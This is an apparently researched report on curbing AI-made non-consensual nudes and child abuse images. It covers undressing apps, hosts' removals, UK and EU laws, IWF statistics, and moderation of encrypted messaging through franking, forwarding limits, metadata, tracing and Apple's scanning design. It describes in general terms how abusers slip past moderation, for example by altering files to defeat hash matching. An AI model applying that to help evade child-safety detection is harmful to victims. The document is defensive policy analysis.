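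The most useful result came a week after the report, when AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual nudes and ran it on the site. A host could run such a test on every new image editor and require a filter on those that fail, without looking at any user's photographs.

Testing a model by generating images with it would be a crime in many countries if it produced CSAM. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) investigates ways to detect, without generating illegal images, whether someone fine-tuned a model on them. A reliable method would let hosts screen uploaded models even when the uploader's description is misleading.

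### The undressing business

Many people who want a fake nude use a website that generates it for them, and never handle a model file. In July 2025 Indicator published an analysis of 85 such sites, which together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and, it estimated, might have been earning up to $36 million a year. The sites relied heavily on ordinary technology companies. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 let customers sign in with a Google account.

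App stores sell similar tools. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in pictures. Together, the apps had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Both totals include downloads and spending by people who used the apps for other purposes, such as swapping faces, so they don't measure demand for fake nudes.

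Advertising brings abuse apps customers who weren't looking for them. The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis found that an undressing service called CrushAI ran more than 8,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025, and that about 90% of its visitors came from Facebook or Instagram. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, describes chatbot sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could generate illegal images. Members of the public had also reached these sites by clicking on advertisements on mainstream social networks.

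### What happened after companies and courts intervened

The biggest change at a hosting site came in May 2025, when pressure from payment companies forced Civitai, which also faced new laws, to ban all models of real people. Its card processor also stopped processing its payments that month.

In July, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 the previous December. The two counts used different methods, but that explains little of such a large increase. Still, 5,000 is only about a seventh of the celebrity models that Civitai had hosted. The others may have survived on private drives and smaller sites, where casual users would have had more trouble finding them.

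The ban also did not cover general-purpose sexual models. Someone with a model that can undress any woman in a photograph doesn't need an adapter trained on one woman's face, so hosts that remove only models named after a person will miss an increasingly important part of the supply.

App stores can act quickly once someone gives them a list. Apple removed 28 apps after the Tech Transparency Project's inquiry, then let two back in when their developers submitted changed versions. This probably reduced the supply for a while, but an outside group had to find the apps first. In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, a guide from the industry's Tech Coalition, Potapov warns developers that a single incident involving intimate images can get their app removed from a store. That threat should have more effect on a company with a popular photo editor than on one that can soon return under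 another name.

In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind CrushAI in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms, saying it had repeatedly evaded ad review. A service that gets 90% of its visitors from two social networks has much to lose from such a ban. But a lawsuit against one advertiser takes months, and its competitors can open new accounts in minutes, so verifying advertisers' identities before they can buy ads is likely to work better.

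In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Indicator's 85 sites show that the market survived. We can't tell from the two traffic figures whether it shrank, because one counts visits and the other counts visitors.

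Pressure from one country may make a service unavailable only there. In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator announced that the company behind three widely used undressing services had withdrawn them from Australia after enforcement action. Customers elsewhere could still use them. By contrast, when a service provider withdrew its service from Mr. Deepfakes, a large site for fake pornography, in May 2025, the whole site closed and its operators said it would not return.

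In these cases, removal made tools harder to find but rarely eliminated them. That still matters for schoolchildren, who often use whatever they find through an advertisement or a store search, as the surge in Grok's output suggested. It matters much less for people already in groups that trade models.

Payment records may help with that second kind of person. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance joined the IWF in an effort to identify customers who buy and sell abuse images, according to a news item on the IWF's page *3,500 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos discovered last year*. This works only when people pay, and many share models and images for free.

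### Laws against the tools

Until recently, most laws on fake nudes and CSAM punished people who made or shared the images. Newer laws also target the tools used to make them, so the police can act before they find an image.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes programs, electronic information and online services, so it could cover both a LoRA file and a website that runs one. It doesn't cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it.

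A hosting site isn't liable if it didn't know that a user had uploaded such a tool and it removed the tool promptly after finding out. This gives a site good reason to act on reports but little reason to look for illegal models itself, which a separate duty to test uploads would require it to do.

In late August 2026, the official text of the Act still marked the offence of adapting a model for this purpose as not yet in force, although press reports in October described it as already illegal. Unless ministers have brought the offence into force since August, prosecutors have to rely on other laws, such as those against the images themselves.

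A separate offence covers tools for making fake intimate images. According to the government's summary of the Act, the offence criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply these tools. The summary does not mention possession. The law firm DWF's briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists the offence as now in force. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on using it.

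The EU's ban on undressing systems, in force since 2 December 2026, is broader than the British offences because it can also apply to a general image editor whose maker took no reasonable precautions. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection and safe prompt design as examples of the safeguards providers need.

It is too early to know whether the EU ban has reduced anything. The ban will be hard to enforce against a website whose anonymous owner is outside Europe, and regulators will probably need app stores, hosts and payment companies to cut such sites off. It is less clear how the ban, like the EU's marking duty, applies to someone who publishes only a model's weights.

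### What the Internet Watch Foundation can count

If these measures worked well, there might be fewer AI-made abuse images. The IWF's analysts search for child sexual abuse images online, assess reports from the public, and record which images are AI-made. The table gives their counts of realistic AI-made images and videos that were criminal under British law.

| Period | AI-made images | AI-made videos |
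|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the half-year figures |

The 2024 image figure comes from subtracting the other numbers from the two-year total of 15,036. According to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), images and videos together rose by 14% in 2025. In the table, this rise was entirely in video, while still images fell by about a third. IWF analysts suspect that some offenders switched to video when better open models came out that year.

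*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 40% more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The comparison uses a 2025 figure of 4,512, slightly below the one in the IWF's annual data, and 2025 was a low year for still images. But if the pace of early 2026 continued, the annual total would also be about 80% above 2024's.

These are counts of what analysts found and assessed, and they can change for reasons unrelated to how much material people make. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its staff look and what the public reports. In 2025, all the realistic AI material came from 491 reports, so a few large collections could change the total considerably. The same child may also appear in many images.

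The analysts can't count what stays on a private computer or in an encrypted chat that nobody reports. They may also mistake AI images for photographs. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that many used to be recognisable by their glossy, polished look, but some now look like ordinary snapshots, badly lit and grainy. The same page says AI-made images were 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded in 2025. AI's share of all existing abuse images may be different.

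Reports from children show some of what circulates in private. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of apparently faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the figures include other kinds of image editing. Reports may also have risen because more children learned that the service exists.

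None of these numbers can show whether a particular ban or removal worked. A better test would be to count the tools before and after the ban or removal, both on the site that acted and on the sites its users were likely to move to.

### Copies, lawful uses and private censors

Deleting a model from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. When Runway, the company that had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024, another account supplied a copy, and Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads of the model a month. Removal works best soon after an upload, before many people have the file. It also works better when hosts share fingerprints of banned files, so that each can block models the others have removed, though even a small change to the file can defeat an exact match.

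Removal also blocks some lawful uses. A consenting adult performer may use a sexual image model, and a satirist may use an adapter trained on a politician's face. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't oppose AI-made erotica and object only to intimate images of real people made without consent. A host can apply that distinction by asking for proof of consent before it accepts a model of a private person and testing whether an image editor will undress a stranger. Banning every model that can draw a naked body would be simpler, but much broader than needed to prevent the harm.

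Companies that fear prosecution often choose a simple rule over case-by-case decisions. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content in response to new British restrictions on pornography, and that performers fear for lawful, consensual work. Those restrictions concern films and pictures rather than AI tools, but a site that hosts AI tools might do the same if its legal duty is vague and it has no staff to judge hard cases.

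Payment companies raise the most serious concern about private censorship because a few of them handle most card payments, and a site that loses its processor may not find another. Civitai said its processor objected even to legal mature AI content. No court had ruled on the matter, and the people whose lawful models lost support had no one to appeal to. The host or store should act first, since it can remove a single model or app. Payment companies should cut off a business only when it exists mainly to make abusive images or refuses to remove them. Any of these companies should give a reason and allow an appeal.

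Limiting where models and abuse apps are offered usually intrudes on privacy far less than scanning messages does. A host that tests an image editor examines a product somebody chose to publish, while a company that scans chats examines all its users' conversations, though nearly all of those users have done nothing wrong. False alarms are also less harmful, since a developer whose app is wrongly flagged loses some sales until an appeal succeeds, whereas a wrongly flagged family photograph can lead the police to investigate a parent.

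Some supply measures involve monitoring people. Through the Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, companies warn each other about suspected child abusers, and Potapov credits it with supporting more than 350,000 enforcement actions. These warnings can stop an offender from moving to another service, but a mistaken one can also harm an innocent person on other services. Requiring identity documents from everyone who downloads a model would be worse, because it would create a list of millions of mostly innocent users while determined abusers got their copies elsewhere. Hosts should verify the people who upload models of real individuals and keep as little data as they can about everyone else.

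## Protecting users of encrypted messaging without reading messages

WhatsApp couldn't see the pictures in the Almendralejo group chats, but it had to know which accounts to deliver them to. An encrypted service usually knows who its users are, whom they contact, which groups they belong to, and when and how often they send messages, and it may know more. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016), which describes an encrypted mode in the Messenger app, says that delivery and read receipts are not end-to-end encrypted. WhatsApp can also see group pictures and descriptions. Signal, a rival app, encrypts these and keeps little more about a user than when the account was created and when it last connected, so it has fewer ways to find abusers.

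A service can use this information and what users choose to report to limit harm without reading anyone's messages. Most of these measures work equally well whether a picture is a photograph, a crude edit or AI-generated. They don't need a detector that keeps up with new models, or a watermark that a local model would leave out.

The simplest measure is to control who can start a conversation. Integrity Institute's *Messaging*, a guide to design choices for online platforms, suggests that strangers should have to send a request before they can chat, and that adults should not be able to message children they have no existing connection with. These limits reduce privacy very little, because the service already knows who is connected to whom. They could make it harder for scammers to reach strangers, however well an AI model writes the first message. They would not stop a student from sharing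 a fake nude with classmates he already knows.

### Reporting a message and proving who sent it

Once an abusive message arrives, the service depends on a recipient to report it. The recipient's app can then send a readable copy to the company's moderators. But a copy alone is weak evidence, since a malicious user could alter the text or invent a message to get someone banned. Screenshots are even weaker now that anyone can fake one with an image model.

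Message franking lets a service check that a reported message is genuine. Facebook's version works as follows:

1. The sender's app puts a long random number, *N*, inside the message. It then computes a tag, *T* = HMAC(*N*, *M*), where *M* is the message including the random number. HMAC is a standard way of making a fingerprint with a key. The tag reveals nothing about the message to someone who doesn't know *N*, and nobody can feasibly find a different message that fits it.
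2. The app encrypts *M* and sends it to Facebook with *T* alongside.
3. Facebook, which can't read *M*, adds a tag of its own, *R* = HMAC(*K*, *T* + context). *K* is a secret key that only Facebook holds, and the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. It passes everything on to the recipient.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message, finds *N* and recomputes *T*. If the result doesn't match the tag that came with the message, the app discards the message without displaying it.
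5. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends *M*, *N*, *R* and the context to Facebook. Facebook recomputes *T*, then *R*. If its *R* matches the one in the report, the message must have come from that sender's device at that time.

The fourth step prevents a sender from writing abuse that the recipient can read but can't report. Facebook learns the content of the reported message but nothing about the rest of the conversation. The recipient's identity is part of the context, so franking can also protect the person reporting. As *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out, someone who reports CSAM can prove that they received it and did not send it.

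Franking takes away some of the sender's deniability. With ordinary encrypted messages, the recipient usually can't prove to outsiders what the sender wrote. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on moderating encrypted services, notes that franking removes this protection against the moderator, though not against people who lack the moderator's key. A newspaper that obtained a franked message couldn't verify it without Facebook's help.

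In 2018 the cryptographer Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender could get around Facebook's first franking design with one encrypted file that opened as an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another. By sending both versions, the sender could keep the abusive one out of the recipient's report. Later designs fix this, but some encrypted services have no franking.

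Moderators also need context. "Serves you right" is cruel after news of a death and harmless after a joke about a hangover. Apps often send several messages with a report; WhatsApp's reviewers receive the last five from the reported user or group. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, point out that checking each message separately isn't enough, because a dishonest reporter can leave some out. Timestamps don't establish the order either, because they can't show whether a person had seen one message before sending the next.

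In the proposed solution, the service counts how many messages each person has sent and received. This takes four counters in a two-person chat and 2*n* in a group of *n* people. Whenever a message is sent or arrives, the service issues a tag that covers the current counts. A report then shows the true order of the messages and how many the reporter omitted. A reporter can also hide the text of a private message while still showing its place in the conversation.

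Namavari and Ristenpart prove that this design is secure under standard cryptographic assumptions, but it has practical problems. Keeping counters for billions of chats is a burden, so they describe a version that stores the counts on users' devices. A malicious recipient's app can also withhold confirmation that it received a valid message, which stops the sender from including that message in a report. The sender's app can detect this and end the conversation, but it can't prove the misbehaviour to a moderator.

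Even perfect franking depends on somebody wanting to report. One uncomfortable member is enough in a class group, but a group of people who joined to trade CSAM may have nobody who wants to report. Meta said in *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021) that reporting was growing by close to 50% a year, which could mean that people found the reporting tools easier to use or that they were receiving more abuse.

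### Which methods providers find useful

The best evidence on how reporting compares with other methods is a small survey from before the current wave of AI content. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed 13 people at 11 companies and organisations in 2021, including staff answering for WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram's messaging service. All 13 providers used reports from users or outsiders. Nine scanned content automatically, and nine used metadata, meaning information about accounts and messages other than their content.

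She asked each provider which of three methods it found most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse. The table shows how many providers chose each method for seven of those kinds.

| Type of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Harassment, threats and extortion | 1 | 1 | 7 |
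| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |

CSAM was the only one of the survey's 12 categories of abuse for which scanning beat user reports. Among the nine providers that used scanning, it also came first for grooming and phishing. Encryption therefore probably harms a service's detection of CSAM most and its detection of harassment much less. Harassment is the survey's closest category to fake nudes of adults.

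These are opinions from a few providers, many of whom Pfefferkorn reached through personal contacts. She didn't define "most useful", so some respondents may have judged by the number of cases found and others by accuracy. Most of the services were not encrypted.

Poor reporting tools may explain part of the result for CSAM. Of the 12 providers with reporting inside their apps, 11 let users report spam but only eight offered an option for CSAM. Pfefferkorn also cites a survey by Thorn, the child-protection non-profit, in which most minors were confident they could use reporting tools but fewer than half had used them for a potentially harmful encounter. With an option such as "a sexual picture of me or someone I know, real or fake", a child would not have to decide whether an AI image counts as pornography or bullying.

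More reports don't always mean better ones. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, it could act on only about 10% of the reports. People recognise threats against themselves more reliably than they judge political claims.

### Slowing down forwarded messages

Forwarding limits restrict how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. WhatsApp cut the limit to five chats in India in 2018, after rumours on the app had led to mob killings, and applied it worldwide in 2019. In 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. The app keeps the count of forwards with the encrypted message, so WhatsApp doesn't have to read the text or identify who started the chain.

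WhatsApp said the five-chat limit reduced forwarding worldwide by 25%, and that the stricter limit cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. Both figures count forwards, not how many people saw a false story. Users can also reset a picture's forward count by saving it and sending it as a new message.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, estimated the effect on how far content spreads. They joined public WhatsApp groups about politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and used hashes that tolerate small changes to follow 784,000 different images from group to group. About 80% of the images that reached at least two groups disappeared within two days, though a few were still circulating two months later.

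They then built a network from the groups, linking any two that shared a member, and simulated a rumour spreading through it like a disease. One user starts with the message. Everyone in a group that receives it is exposed, and each exposed person has some chance of forwarding it, up to a limit on the number of groups. They compared limits of five, 20 and 256.

The lower limits slowed the message about tenfold, and up to 100-fold in some comparisons with the 256 limit, but a message that was catchy enough still reached everyone. When the researchers used the real gaps between posts to set the pace, a message in the Indian network reached 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with the limit at five. Spread was far slower in Indonesia, where reaching 80% of users took more than two weeks.

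The simulation covers only public groups, while most conversations on WhatsApp are private. It also holds each person's willingness to share constant under every forwarding limit, although the extra effort of sharing under a tighter limit might put some people off. A message's reach also depends on group size. Groups could hold 256 people at the time, so a message forwarded to five full groups could reach nearly 1,300 people. WhatsApp has since raised the maximum to 1,024, so five forwards can now reach more than 5,000.

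A delay is useful when someone can act during it. Police can respond to a rumour about kidnappers before a crowd gathers, and fact-checkers, including those who answer questions through tiplines, can publish a correction. De Freitas Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp could also temporarily restrict forwarding by suspect accounts during elections. Forwarding limits do not help against a scammer who writes to one victim at a time, or against a fake nude posted in a class chat, which reaches its audience without being forwarded.

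It is also unclear how much people's beliefs would change if they saw fewer viral messages. The political scientist Tiago Ventura and colleagues tested this in Brazil during the three weeks before the 2022 presidential election. They paid WhatsApp users to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, video and audio and not to open such files. These participants could still exchange text messages with their families and friends.

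Participants remembered seeing significantly fewer of the campaign's false rumours than the comparison group, but they were no better at telling true stories from false ones and no less politically polarised. Three weeks may be too short to undo beliefs formed over years, and participants could still hear the rumours elsewhere. The treatment was also much stronger than a forwarding limit, because it removed nearly all media, including true stories. A service that slows forwarding before an election should therefore expect people to see fewer falsehoods, but not count on changing what they believe. The experiment provides little evidence about scams, where a single convincing message can cost someone their savings.

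### Finding abusers by how their accounts behave

A service can also look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users. In a 2019 white paper, WhatsApp gave the example of an account that registers and, five minutes later, tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds. Other signs include quickly creating dozens of groups and sending messages without showing the "typing" indicator. A program combines such signs into a score, and the service can respond with a warning, a limit on new chats or a ban.

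In Pfefferkorn's survey, the nine providers that used metadata all looked at network addresses, account names and the frequency of actions, and all used it to find spam and bots. Eight used it to help find CSAM and five to find harassment. A human-rights assessment that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR also recommended analysing metadata and behaviour, according to Meta's *Independent Assessment* (2022). In *Connect with confidence*, Meta says it uses machine learning to disable accounts that interact inappropriately with children, but gives no figures for how well this works.

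WhatsApp has published several counts of the accounts it bans:

| Accounts banned | Period | What WhatsApp said about them |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 million a month | Early 2019 | Bulk or automated messaging; over 75% had no recent user report, and about 20% were banned at registration |
| More than 300,000 a month | Undated | Suspected sharing of CSAM |
| 9.9 million | January 2025, India only | All violations; about 1.3 million banned before any user report |
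| 6.8 million | First half of 2025 | Linked to scam centres |

These numbers show that a service can act on a large scale without reading messages, but they don't measure how much abuse it misses. A scam centre may replace a banned account within minutes, so thousands of bans can come from one criminal group. The figures also don't include error rates. If 1% of 2 million monthly bans were mistakes, 20,000 people a month would lose their accounts.

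Some innocent people behave like spammers. A volunteer organising flood relief may set up ten groups in an evening and add hundreds of strangers, and a migrant with a new SIM card may message everyone they know. Losing WhatsApp can cut them off from relatives, customers and doctors. A temporary limit on new chats does much less damage than a ban and still slows spammers, so it makes sense to start there and have a person review permanent bans.

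Account behaviour is a better sign of an AI-written scam than the text. In August 2025 WhatsApp and OpenAI described disrupting a Cambodian scam centre that had used ChatGPT to write its opening messages, which led victims to a WhatsApp chat. A language model can write a different message to every victim, which defeats filters that look for repeated text, but the scammer still has to register accounts and contact many strangers. AI agents could weaken some behavioural signals, though, by chatting at a human pace or imitating the typing indicator. Signals that cost money to fake, such as the age of an account or a phone number with no history of abuse, should stay useful for longer.

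Metadata such as a list of contacts can show that an official has been talking to a journalist, or that a woman has called an abortion clinic. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025) argues that services should judge moderation methods by how much data they expose as well as by their accuracy. For example, a service could count the strangers each account has contacted that day and then delete the list of contacts.

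The Integrity Institute suggests using metadata to judge how much privacy people expect. Close friends in a small group want more privacy, while people talking to new contacts want more protection. This rule is sensible for scams and spam, but it would apply the least scrutiny to class group chats, where fake nudes often spread. Protection in those chats has to rely mostly on users reporting the images.

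### Judging a group by its name and picture

Some encrypted messaging groups advertise their purpose, so a service can act against them without reading their messages. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, finalised guidance on how to do this in November 2026. According to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026), a service may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a British police report. Ofcom admitted that this kind of enforcement "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

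When a group has an illegal picture, treating every member alike can interfere with innocent users. Some may have joined through a misleading link, or a friend may have added them without asking. If any member can change the picture, a malicious one could upload an illegal image to get the others into trouble. Slang also changes quickly, and a term that abusers use may have an innocent meaning elsewhere.

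These risks matter more because the new rules also require services to permanently ban adults they discover sharing CSAM or grooming children. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. They include exceptions for victims, and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, since an abuser could send someone CSAM to harass them. Franking could help such people show that someone else sent them the images.

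A cautious service could close a suspicious group at once but require evidence about an individual, such as a reported message or a role as the group's administrator, before banning that person. Closing a group by mistake inconveniences its members, but they can start another. This approach works the same way for CSAM groups whether or not the images inside are AI-made. The group's own picture is a partial exception, because detecting a newly generated one requires a classifier rather than hash matching.

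The guidance doesn't help with groups that don't advertise their purpose. The boys in Almendralejo had no reason to give their group an incriminating name, and careful abusers can choose a harmless one, such as "Sunday football". Signal can't see group names. Ofcom also said it has no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate users' devices, so the guidance doesn't require scanning on them.

### Tracing the first sender

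India goes further than Britain by requiring large messaging services to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message. The requirement is in its 2021 rules for online platforms and applies to services with more than five million registered users in the country. A court or an authorised government body can order a service to identify the originator for serious offences, including threats to public order, rape and CSAM, but only if less intrusive means would not work. The service doesn't have to hand over the content of any other message. If the first sender was abroad, the rules treat the first person to send the message within India as the originator.

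Supporters argue that police investigating a lynching or a widely shared abuse video need to know who started it, and that forwarding otherwise hides that person completely. There are three main proposals for how a service could comply.

In 2019 V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposed attaching the originator's phone number to every message that people can forward. The number could be visible to recipients, or encrypted so that only WhatsApp could reveal it after a court order. Manoj Prabhakaran, a cryptographer at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, objected that criminals could use a modified app to attach somebody else's number. Encrypting the number would also require a key that could unmask the first sender of any forwarded message, and that key would be an obvious target for hackers and governments.

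Another proposal is to store a hash of every message along with its sender. When the police found an unlawful message, the service would hash it and look up who had sent it first. Adding a space or cropping a picture would change an exact hash, so the lookup would no longer lead to the original sender, and AI tools can easily produce a thousand slightly different versions. The service would also have to keep records about everyone's messages, because it can't know in advance which ones a court will ask about. Anyone with access to the records could take a known text, such as a protest leaflet, and find the people who sent it. This ability conflicts with the strict definition of end-to-end encryption that Knodel and colleagues use.

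The cryptographers Nirvan Tyagi, Ian Miers and Thomas Ristenpart designed a more private method, called traceback, in 2019. Each time someone forwards a message, the service stores an encrypted pointer to the previous copy. The service can read the pointers only if a recipient reports the message and supplies a key, and it can then follow the chain back one sender at a time. Messages that nobody reports stay untraceable. This avoids the worst problem with stored hashes, but the service still has to store data for every message, and a single hostile recipient can expose a long chain of people who never wrote to them.

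None of these methods identifies the author. Someone who copies a deepfake from a website into WhatsApp becomes its first sender there, even if they meant to warn their family about it, while the person who generated it stays hidden. Copying and pasting also starts a new chain. The Indian rule makes this worse for content from abroad, because it can put the first Indian who passed it on under legal suspicion.

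WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in 2021, and its lawyer told the court in 2024 that the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The company's objection is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because tracing can reveal what someone sent to a trusted friend three forwards earlier, whereas franking lets a person reveal a message they received. For a single serious crime, police can often start with a recipient who reports the message, find out who sent it to them, and then question the sender or get a warrant for their phone. This is slower and may fail if someone has deleted the message, but it doesn't require a service to make everyone's messages traceable in advance.

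## Scanning on the device before encryption

A service learns nothing from reporting tools about a group in which every member wants the pictures. People who trade CSAM form such groups, and client-side scanning is the main proposal for finding them. Software on the phone checks each picture before the app encrypts it or after the recipient's app decrypts it. Depending on the design, the software may then warn the phone's owner, block the picture from being sent, or report it to the company or the police.

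Most of the dispute is about whether the phone reports what it finds. A phone can blur a nude picture without notifying anyone and leave its owner to decide what to do. But if it reports a match, an outsider gets information about a private message, which conflicts with the strict definition of end-to-end encryption that Knodel and colleagues use.

### Apple's design, step by step

In August 2021 Apple announced an unusually detailed design for a scanner that reports. It applied to photographs on their way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, but a messaging app could follow similar steps. Apple explained the design in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and in a longer security review (2021) that it released the same month:

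1. Child-protection organisations give Apple hashes of known CSAM. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations, in countries with different governments, have supplied independently. It encrypts this list and puts the same copy on every phone as part of the operating system.
2. When a photograph is about to go to iCloud, the phone computes its NeuralHash. This fingerprint stays the same if someone crops the picture slightly, resizes it or turns it black and white.
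3. The phone compares the fingerprint with the encrypted list by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that can reveal which items two lists share and nothing about the rest. The phone itself never learns the result. It seals the result in an encrypted "safety voucher", along with a small copy of the picture, and uploads the voucher with the photograph.
4. Each voucher contains one share of a secret key, which Apple's servers can extract only if the photograph matched. Below a threshold, initially 30 matches, the servers can't rebuild the key or open any voucher. Phones also send dummy vouchers so that Apple can't count an account's real matches.
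5. Once an account passes the threshold, the servers can open the vouchers for its matching photographs and no others. An Apple employee looks at the small copies. If they show CSAM, Apple closes the account and reports it to NCMEC.

Apple later added a check after the servers open the vouchers and before an employee looks at the small copies. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's plan to compare the small copies with the list again, using a second, unrelated kind of hash. This would catch harmless pictures that somebody had doctored to fool NeuralHash.

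The threshold is there because even a tiny error rate affects many people when a system has many users. Apple compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list and got three false matches. At that rate, a person with 10,000 photographs has a 0.03% chance of at least one false match. Among 100 million such people, about 30,000 would have at least one, but very few would reach the threshold of thirty.

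To set the threshold, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times worse than it had measured. A library of *n* photographs then produces λ = *n*/1,000,000 false matches on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is roughly

λ³⁰ / (30! × exp(λ)),

where 30! is 30 × 29 × … × 1. This stays below one in a trillion, the limit Apple had promised, until the library exceeds about 5.7 million photographs. In practice the errors are not quite independent. Someone may have forty nearly identical shots of one scene, and if one of them matches by accident, the others probably will too. The human review has to catch such cases.

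A threshold also gives offenders some room. A person could store a couple of dozen known abuse images without Apple ever finding out.

Critics objected at once. Within weeks, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different pictures with the same hash. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In August 2023, Apple (2023) explained why in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted the company to go ahead. According to AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*, Apple warned that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search encrypted messages for other types. Apple had answered this worry in 2021 by saying that its two-country rule, its human reviewers and its own refusal would stop any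 government that tried, but by 2023 it no longer thought the system was worth the risk.

### Known files and new ones

NeuralHash checks whether two files are versions of the same picture. Apple says it "is not an ML classifier", and it cannot recognise CSAM from what an image shows. It would therefore miss a newly generated nude until child-protection organisations had listed it, and its maker could generate another in seconds.

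Apple's precautions would have lengthened this delay. A hash had to come from organisations in two countries, and the list changed only when Apple released a new version of the operating system. Both rules make it harder for a government to secretly add something to the list, but they also mean a new image could circulate for weeks or months before phones detected it. Matching works much better for images that people have shared for years.

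Only a classifier can find images that nobody has listed, and its main problem is that such images are rare. Suppose a service carries 1 billion images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal, and a classifier finds 90% of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. For comparison, suppose 600 of the illegal images are copies of listed files, and a hash match finds 95% of those. The hash match's false-alarm rate is the one Apple measured, and the other figures are invented.

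| | Classifier | Hash match |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images found | 900 | 570 |
| Innocent images flagged | About 1 million | 30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 1,100 | 95% |
| Newly generated images it can find | Most | None until somebody lists them |

The classifier's false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to less than one in a million for even half of its flags to be correct.

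A large company could afford to check a million flags a day. At ten seconds each, that takes about 2,800 hours, or 350 full-time staff. The greater problem is the intrusion on the people in the pictures. A classifier's mistakes tend to be pictures that resemble CSAM, such as toddlers in the bath, children on a beach and photographs that young-looking adults meant for a partner. Strangers would look at hundreds of thousands of these every day. A threshold like Apple's would help less here because the mistakes would cluster in the same accounts, such as those of new parents, who may send thirty bath pictures in a month.

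Few independent measurements of real scanners exist. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped Microsoft develop the PhotoDNA matching tool, has put its false-match rate at about one in 50 billion. For classifiers, the European Commission's 2022 impact assessment cites Thorn, a child-protection non-profit that sells detection software. Thorn said it could set its classifier so that 99.9% of flagged images were CSAM while it still found 80% of the CSAM in the test set.

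The 99.9% depends on how much of the test set was illegal, so it doesn't show that this classifier is better than the one in the table. If half of the test set was illegal, the false-alarm rate was about 0.08%. On the imaginary service, the same classifier would find 800 illegal images and flag 800,000 innocent ones. A company or regulator judging a scanner for private messages should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs, because the share of correct flags in a laboratory test is of very little use to them.

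In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC, after companies had done their own checks, and found that 99,375 of them, or 48%, were not criminally relevant under German law. This share is not the error rate of any scanner, because the reports came from hash matches, classifiers and users, and some involved pictures that companies must report in the United States but that are legal in Germany. Still, the police received personal details about tens of thousands of people who, on the evidence in the reports, had broken no German law.

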